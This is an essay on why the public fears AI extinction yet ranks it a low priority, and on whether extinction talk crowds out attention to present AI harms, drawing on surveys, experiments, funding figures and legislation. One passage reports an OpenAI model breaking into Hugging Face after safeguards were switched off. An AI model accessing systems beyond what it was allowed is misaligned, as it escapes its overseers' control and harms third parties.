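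If people respond to extinction as these students did to the shock, a 1% chance and a 10% chance would alarm them about equally, and a sceptic who corrected the number would reassure few people. The closest evidence on AI comes from *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in which 1,100 people in Germany assessed 71 statements about what AI might do. The risks and benefits they saw accounted for 96.4% of the variation in how good or bad they judged the scenarios to be. The perceived likelihood of the scenarios made no significant difference.

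That may not be neglect of probability, although it looks like it. A sensible person can judge whether it would be good for AI to make political decisions without considering whether it ever will. A better test would be to tell each of three randomly chosen groups a different risk of extinction from AI (0.1%, 1% or 10%), and then ask how much they would give up to prevent it.

### What fiction adds

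Fiction gives people a scenario they can easily imagine. In a 2019 paper, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about AI, surveyed about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identified four hopes, each paired with a fear. People's hope that AI will bring longer lives is paired with a fear of losing their humanity, leisure with becoming obsolete, gratification with becoming alienated from one another, and power over their enemies with AI rising up against them. The last pair fits Čapek's play, in which governments arm robots that a factory first made as cheap workers.

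Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan then asked 1,078 British adults about these eight stories. Only two stories, about easier lives and longer lives, made people more excited than worried. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots. Respondents also felt they had no control over how AI develops, which is one of the feelings that contribute to dread.

Most robots in films resemble humans. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* cites a count of robots in the 134 science-fiction films rated highest on IMDb. Of the 108 robots with AI, 74 had a human shape, and 68 of those could interact almost as well as a person. A character like that can be a villain who has a motive, makes threats and is defeated at the end. Biased hiring software harms people without any such villain, and so does gradual disempowerment, in which many people behave reasonably for decades and the result is still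 bad.

Stories can do without a villain, though. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) cites two works of fiction about the loss of human agency, E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909) and the film *WALL-E*. Forster's people depend on a machine for everything, and they die when it breaks down. But even *WALL-E*, whose passengers have grown helpless through comfort, has an autopilot that fights the captain for control of the ship. Audiences may also see a mind where there is none. *Method, Mind, and Morality* describes how ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, dazzled its users, and how Douglas Hofstadter named the tendency to see mental abilities in simple computers the "ELIZA effect".

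Showing that films change what people believe is much harder. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) repeats the common view that science fiction influences how people see AI, but does not test it. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter came closer to testing it in a 2018 survey experiment on "killer robots". People who had watched more of the frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the link was stronger among the keenest viewers if the researchers reminded them of such films first. This may be because the films made people wary or because wary people like such films.

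Studies of whether films about other dangers change opinion have had mixed results. After *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 disaster film about climate change, Anthony Leiserowitz found that 83% of Americans who had seen it were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who had not. About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, but polls taken before and after found little change in opinion. Most of those viewers had lived with the threat of nuclear war for years. Films may have more influence on how people see a danger they know mainly from fiction, which is how many people knew AI until recently.

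### Why the scale of extinction adds so little

Other mechanisms weaken the response to extinction, including insensitivity to scale. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If people react to the image of one dying bird and hardly adjust for the number, eight billion human deaths may not feel much worse than eight million.

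Schubert and colleagues tested whether people see anything special about extinction. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. A large majority ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked this majority whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The first difference involves four times as many deaths as the second, but only the second includes the end of human history. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised the comparison, thought the second difference was greater and expected most people to disagree with him.

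| Version of the question | British adults who chose the second difference | American adults who did |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and humanity would otherwise have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about most people. More participants chose the second difference when the question drew attention away from the immediate deaths or towards the future, which suggests that they otherwise treated extinction mainly as a very large number of deaths, only somewhat worse than killing 80% of humanity. That answer is reasonable for someone who cares mainly about people alive now. But it means that the loss Bostrom and Ord consider the worst part of extinction adds little to most people's concern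 unless somebody points it out, though the questions did not mention AI.

People also respond less strongly to a threat that seems far off. Schubert and colleagues cite two earlier surveys in which most of the people who expected humanity to die out thought it would take at least 500 years. Coxon's warning was about this decade, which may be partly why it spread. In experiments with over 10,000 people, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found more concern about immediate AI risks such as job loss than about AI threatening humanity, according to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities.

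People also often feel safer than those around them. Workers in Carbone and colleagues' study thought, on average, that they were less at risk from cyberattacks than others of the same age and skill. Extinction would kill everyone, so people can't take comfort in being safer from it than others, but they can still regard preventing it as someone else's job.

### How high concern and low priority fit together

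*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of Americans about extinction from any cause. Of 185 respondents, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general", but they did not have to weigh it against other issues. When another 251 respondents ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes.

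People ranked extinction risk low even though they thought extinction was possible and could be made less likely. In the first survey, the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and 92% thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk. But the median respondent also thought the chance would have to reach 30% before preventing extinction became society's highest priority. In China, the two medians were 15% and 40%. Participants in the second American survey thought governments were the most able to reduce the risk and individual citizens the least, which gives voters another reason to leave the matter to others.

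People may give higher estimates of extinction risk when a question names AI. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes earlier work in which the median American put the chance of extinction from AI alone by 2100 at about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. The 15% median is three times the American median that Coleman and colleagues found for all causes together. The samples and questions differed, but YouGov found a gap in the same direction in 2023 between AI and extinction in general.

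Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everybody in a city of one million. This lowered the median probability at which they thought extinction should come first, from 20% to 9.5%, but hardly affected how they would divide resources between preventing extinction and other issues. In another experiment, a lesson of 10 to 15 minutes on multiplying the probability of a harm by its size did not change priorities either, though it lowered the median estimate of the risk from 12% to 5%. People apparently don't base their priorities on the odds, or at least not on the odds they report. They may think it more urgent to relieve suffering that is already happening.

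These findings suggest how nearly three-quarters of Americans can be concerned that AI threatens human survival while very few voters name AI as a top issue. A direct question about survival brings to mind something dreadful that films have made easy to picture, and the low odds do little to reduce the dread. When a pollster asks for the two most important issues, people think of rent and hospitals. The loss of the whole human future might lead people to rank extinction above these, but most people give that loss little weight.

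This account combines studies of different dangers, and most of those studies were not about AI. Some voters may also answer both questions as they do because they have more pressing problems, rather than because of a bias.

### Explaining a fear does not refute it

If people would fear extinction from AI whether or not it was likely, their fear would be evidence of neither danger nor safety. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10% and then learns that most people are worried. If people are one and a half times as likely to worry when a danger is real, the estimate should rise to about 14%. If they are equally likely to worry either way, it should stay at 10% rather than fall.

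Sunstein's newspaper column of 28 February 2020 shows how easily an explanation of why people fear something can be mistaken for a reason to dismiss the fear. He attributed much of the growing alarm about the coronavirus to probability neglect. He admitted that nobody yet knew how large the threat was, but thought that many people were more frightened than they had reason to be. He may have been right about how they were thinking, but the pandemic went on to kill millions of people.

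The psychological explanation is more persuasive as a criticism of the fear of nuclear power, because decades of accident records and radiation studies show that the technology has killed far fewer people than its reputation suggests. That evidence establishes that the fear is excessive, and dread helps explain why. No comparable record exists for superintelligence, so a critic who attributes the fear of it to dread or films still has to answer the argument about training, goals and power.

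Psychology matters more for the probabilities that experts give, because those are human judgments. Experts could estimate too high because a scenario is vivid, or too low because nothing like it has happened before. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger, so these biases are a reason to trust any particular estimate less, but not to replace it with a lower one. Fiction may mislead sceptics too, since a danger that sounds like a film plot is easy to dismiss for that reason alone.

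## Whether attention to extinction displaces attention to present harms

A person can accept that AI might one day kill everyone and still object to how much other people talk about it. The objection is that attention is limited, so when senators or newspapers spend time on extinction, they have less for fraud, biased software and chatbots that harm children. This is a claim about cause and effect, and researchers have tested parts of it, though critics tend to treat it as obvious.

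### The charge and its authors

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Three days later, four researchers who had warned about language models in a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots" replied. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter steered debate towards imagined "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harm AI companies were already doing. They listed exploited workers, data taken without payment, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, which they had proposed themselves two years earlier.

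Others argued that a focus on extinction also distracts governments. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that company research on existential risk served to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords also said that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) claims that such concerns divert both funding and political attention.

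Critics again argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms when the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. She thinks talk of extinction is convenient for the executives whether or not they believe it. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but cites the science-policy expert Jack Stilgoe, who says that such claims may create a smokescreen for real dangers even if nobody intends it.

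The charge combines at least four claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

- Talk of extinction makes people worry less about present harms.
- It takes up news space that present harms would otherwise have had.
- It takes money from work on present harms.
- It keeps governments from passing laws against them.

Ball also complains about blame. Many reports said that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue" when it broke into Hugging Face. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had switched off safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Stories about uncontrollable machines could leave people just as worried about present harms but less inclined to hold companies responsible for them. The experiments and surveys below did not test whether they do.

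### What extinction headlines do to other worries

The most direct evidence on whether worry about extinction displaces worry about present harms comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

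In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across groups. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome ("capability"), how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

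The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines. The figure in brackets is a p-value, adjusted for the number of tests. It is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability for existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28 (under 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
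| Capability for existential harm, 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Capability for immediate harm, 1–5 | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability for immediate harm, 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven ratings of immediate harm also rose, whereas distraction should have lowered them. Only one of those rises was statistically significant, so the results don't establish that extinction stories make people more worried about bias or job losses.

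The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in May, which only just missed significance and is the study's best evidence for distraction. It did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. The June estimate has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, which rules out a fall as large as the one in May but not a fall of 0.1 or 0.2. The paper's title is therefore a little too strong, as is its discussion's statement that reading about existential risk "does not reduce concern for immediate harms". The results section is worded more carefully, reporting no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. Hoes was also careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

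Participants also thought existential harm was less likely than immediate harm, but rated its impact about the same. This fits the earlier finding that people don't treat extinction as much worse than other disasters.

Participants read five headlines in one afternoon, which is a poor substitute for months of news. The control group read nothing, whereas in a newspaper an extinction story replaces another story, perhaps one about deepfakes. The ratings also didn't force a choice, since participants could give both dangers nine out of ten, as many people do when pollsters ask about concern. The participants were ordinary members of the public, who do not decide what goes on a front page or a Senate committee's agenda. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise says that the experiments count against distraction in individual minds but leave open what happens to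 institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

### The finite pool of worry

Psychologist Elke Weber's "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so concern about the environment falls as other troubles grow. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews the evidence, which is mixed. Concern about climate change seems to have fallen in Britain and the United States during the recession that began in 2008. Among farmers in Argentina, greater concern about the climate went with less concern about politics. In a more recent experiment, Europeans supported climate policies less when the message also mentioned Covid or Russian military aggression.

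Covid was a much larger test, because a new and frightening threat arrived everywhere within weeks. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, people's views of how serious climate change was did not change significantly, and on the fourth they fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. During lockdown, 55% thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world than Covid, while 33% thought the opposite. But the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, found that Facebook users in the United States shared 80% less about climate change as the virus spread.

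In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found that as people in the United States, Italy and China worried more about Covid, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. The researchers concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

Worry about one threat may even increase worry about another. Błaszczyk and Dyczek used a survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. Among those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were very or rather worried about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those it had affected least. The survey took place only once, so it can't show that the war caused the difference. People who are anxious by temperament might report both a greater effect from the war and more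 worry about extreme weather.

If attention to AI works the same way, extinction stories could crowd present harms out of the news without making anyone less worried about them. But Covid was an extreme case. "Covid" appeared in about ten times as many British tweets as "climate" had before the pandemic, whereas existential risks appeared in only about 7% of the articles on AI's harms that Allaham and colleagues studied. Even if each of those articles had replaced one about present harms, they would have displaced only about one in fourteen. September 2026 may have been different, because some evening bulletins led with extinction and so could not lead with another story.

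### Which risks move people to act

Worry has little effect on politics unless people act on it, and warning them about extinction seems to be a poor way to get them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the one most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. Each person therefore saw each message about three times.

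Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues write for people who already worry about extinction, and they want the public to demand laws that would reduce the risk, not to play it down.

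This method forces people to choose, which prevents them from rating everything highly, but it yields only a ranking. One theme would have come last even if all 18 messages would have persuaded people to contact their representatives. Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say about a theme. One odd message about AI as a therapist lowered the average for mental health, and a badly written message could have done the same for extinction. Respondents also only reported what would make them act, and some might not have followed through.

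Google search data, though crude, point the same way. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly after the one-sentence statement of May 2023 and hardly changed when governments met at Bletchley Park that November. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when news broke of Adam Raine's suicide. Searches for "AI extinction" rose a little at the same time, so a story about a present harm may have drawn some attention to extinction risk.

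The paper attributes the weak response partly to people's reluctance to think about death and their poor grasp of exponential growth, but acknowledges that nobody has tested either explanation on AI. Its survey also came eleven months before Coxon's post, which got a faster response from politicians than any earlier warning. Senators can evidently be receptive to a message from an insider even when voters in a survey are not.

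### Whether the money comes from the same place

Work on extinction risk and work on present harms have both received more money since 2023, but the figures are hard to compare. *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that the grant-maker Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20–40 million. Some of this money may go to causes other than AI. The research group FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

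On the other side, ten American foundations announced in November 2023 that they would give more than $200 million to make AI serve the public, but did not say over how many years. In October 2025 a similar group, which included the Ford and MacArthur foundations, launched Humanity AI with $500 million over five years. It covers education and the arts as well as harms such as job loss. The Ford Foundation also increased its support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. It gave the group $570,000 over five years in 2021 (about $110,000 a year) and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023 (about $440,000 a year), shortly after extinction risk from AI first became a major news story.

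These totals don't support the claim that money moved from one cause to the other. The donors are mostly different, and they give for different reasons. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of AI safety that also funds work on global health and farm animals. Money it spends on preventing an AI takeover might otherwise have bought mosquito nets, but probably would not have funded a campaign against biased hiring software.

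Displacement is more likely in a government institute with a fixed budget and a limited number of specialists. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. However, the institute also set up a team to study criminal misuse of AI, including the creation of child abuse images, so it still worked on present harms related to security and had not abandoned them in favour of extinction.

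### What each side has got into law

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the charge of distraction as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to propose laws about future AI. The second premise is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They conclude that the charge is "largely unsupported". Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

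Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. ChatGPT is a better explanation for that growth than warnings about extinction are, and it probably led to the warnings as well. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk.

Much of the evidence against displacement shows that attention to present harms has held steady or grown. This does not rule out displacement, because that attention might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Suppose a legislature holds 10 hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. Warnings of extinction then raise the number to 20, half of them about extinction. Present harms still get 10 hearings, but if they would have had 15 without the warnings, they have lost five. Nobody can observe how many they would have had, so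 neither critics nor defenders can show whether the loss occurred.

The record since 2024 at least shows that laws of both kinds can pass:

| Measure | Main target | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, United States, 2025 | Present harms | Makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent |
| SB 53, California, from January 2026 | Catastrophe | Requires published safety plans and incident reports within 15 days; protects whistleblowers |
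| SB 243, California, from January 2026 | Present harms | Requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide |
| Lawsuits against OpenAI by Florida and then eight other states, June and October 2026 | Present harms | Allege that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not |
| Ban on "nudification" apps, European Union, from December 2026 | Present harms | Bans apps that make fake nude images of people, and AI-generated child abuse material |
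| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | Catastrophe | Requires published safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours |

Newsom signed California's two laws about two weeks apart in the autumn of 2025, which makes it hard to argue that one kind of law blocks the other. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, a small sum for a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold at which the law applies. Supporters of both causes have won far less than they want, since publishing a safety plan will not stop a superintelligence and a lawsuit over a teenager's death comes too late to prevent it.

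The best example of a setback for efforts against present harms comes from Europe. The amendment that banned nudification apps also postponed the EU's rules for "high-risk" AI, which cover uses such as hiring and credit, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models had begun to apply in August 2025. The European Commission justified the delay by saying that technical standards were not ready and that companies needed simpler rules. Companies would have made these arguments about cost even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction, though a critic could read the delay as giving catastrophe priority over discrimination.

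The American elections of November 2026 were a better test of Lennard's suspicion, because they came only eight weeks after Coxon's post. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. If executives had hoped that talk of extinction would make voters forget about data centres, it did not. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly, that groups in favour of AI safety did well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

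### Rules that serve both causes, and rules that don't

Some rules help with both present and catastrophic harms. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that outrage over chatbot suicides could lead to testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help guard against a catastrophe. An inspector with the power to delay a model because it encourages teenagers to kill themselves could delay another because it helps people make a pathogen. They compare this with environmental policy, where campaigns about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one cause.

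The two sides also have some of the same opponents. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing their own AI laws. It would have blocked enforcement of deepfake laws as well as laws on catastrophic risk, and child safety campaigners opposed it alongside people who feared an AI takeover. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, used to make the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out, he wrote that he had been wrong, and that the two coalitions had often benefited from each other's work even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. His retraction carries some weight because he still rejects the case for expecting a takeover.

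But rules that address both extinction and present harms do not appear automatically. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that a campaign about chatbots could produce only an age limit. SB 53 has the opposite gap. It defines a catastrophe as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. That threshold is far below extinction, but a chatbot that harms users one at a time would not meet it. New York's revenue threshold would leave out most makers of nudification apps because they are small businesses. The pause that the Future of Life Institute wanted in 2023 would have left every existing model on sale.

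In other cases, work on extinction risk and work on present harms compete directly. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and abusive material from training data, which may make a model fairer but do little to keep a more powerful one under control. An evaluator who spends a month testing for deception can't use that month to test for discrimination. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, lets outsiders study its biases and reduces a few companies' control over the technology. But it also lets anyone remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the published copies.

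Attention to present harms can also displace attention to extinction. When Newsom vetoed the catastrophic-risk bill in 2024, one of his reasons was that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that might prove just as disruptive. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said that AI's current problems deserved people's full attention. Gebru and Bender would agree with that statement, but Meta builds very large models and has an obvious interest in keeping regulators from focusing on the dangers of its next one.
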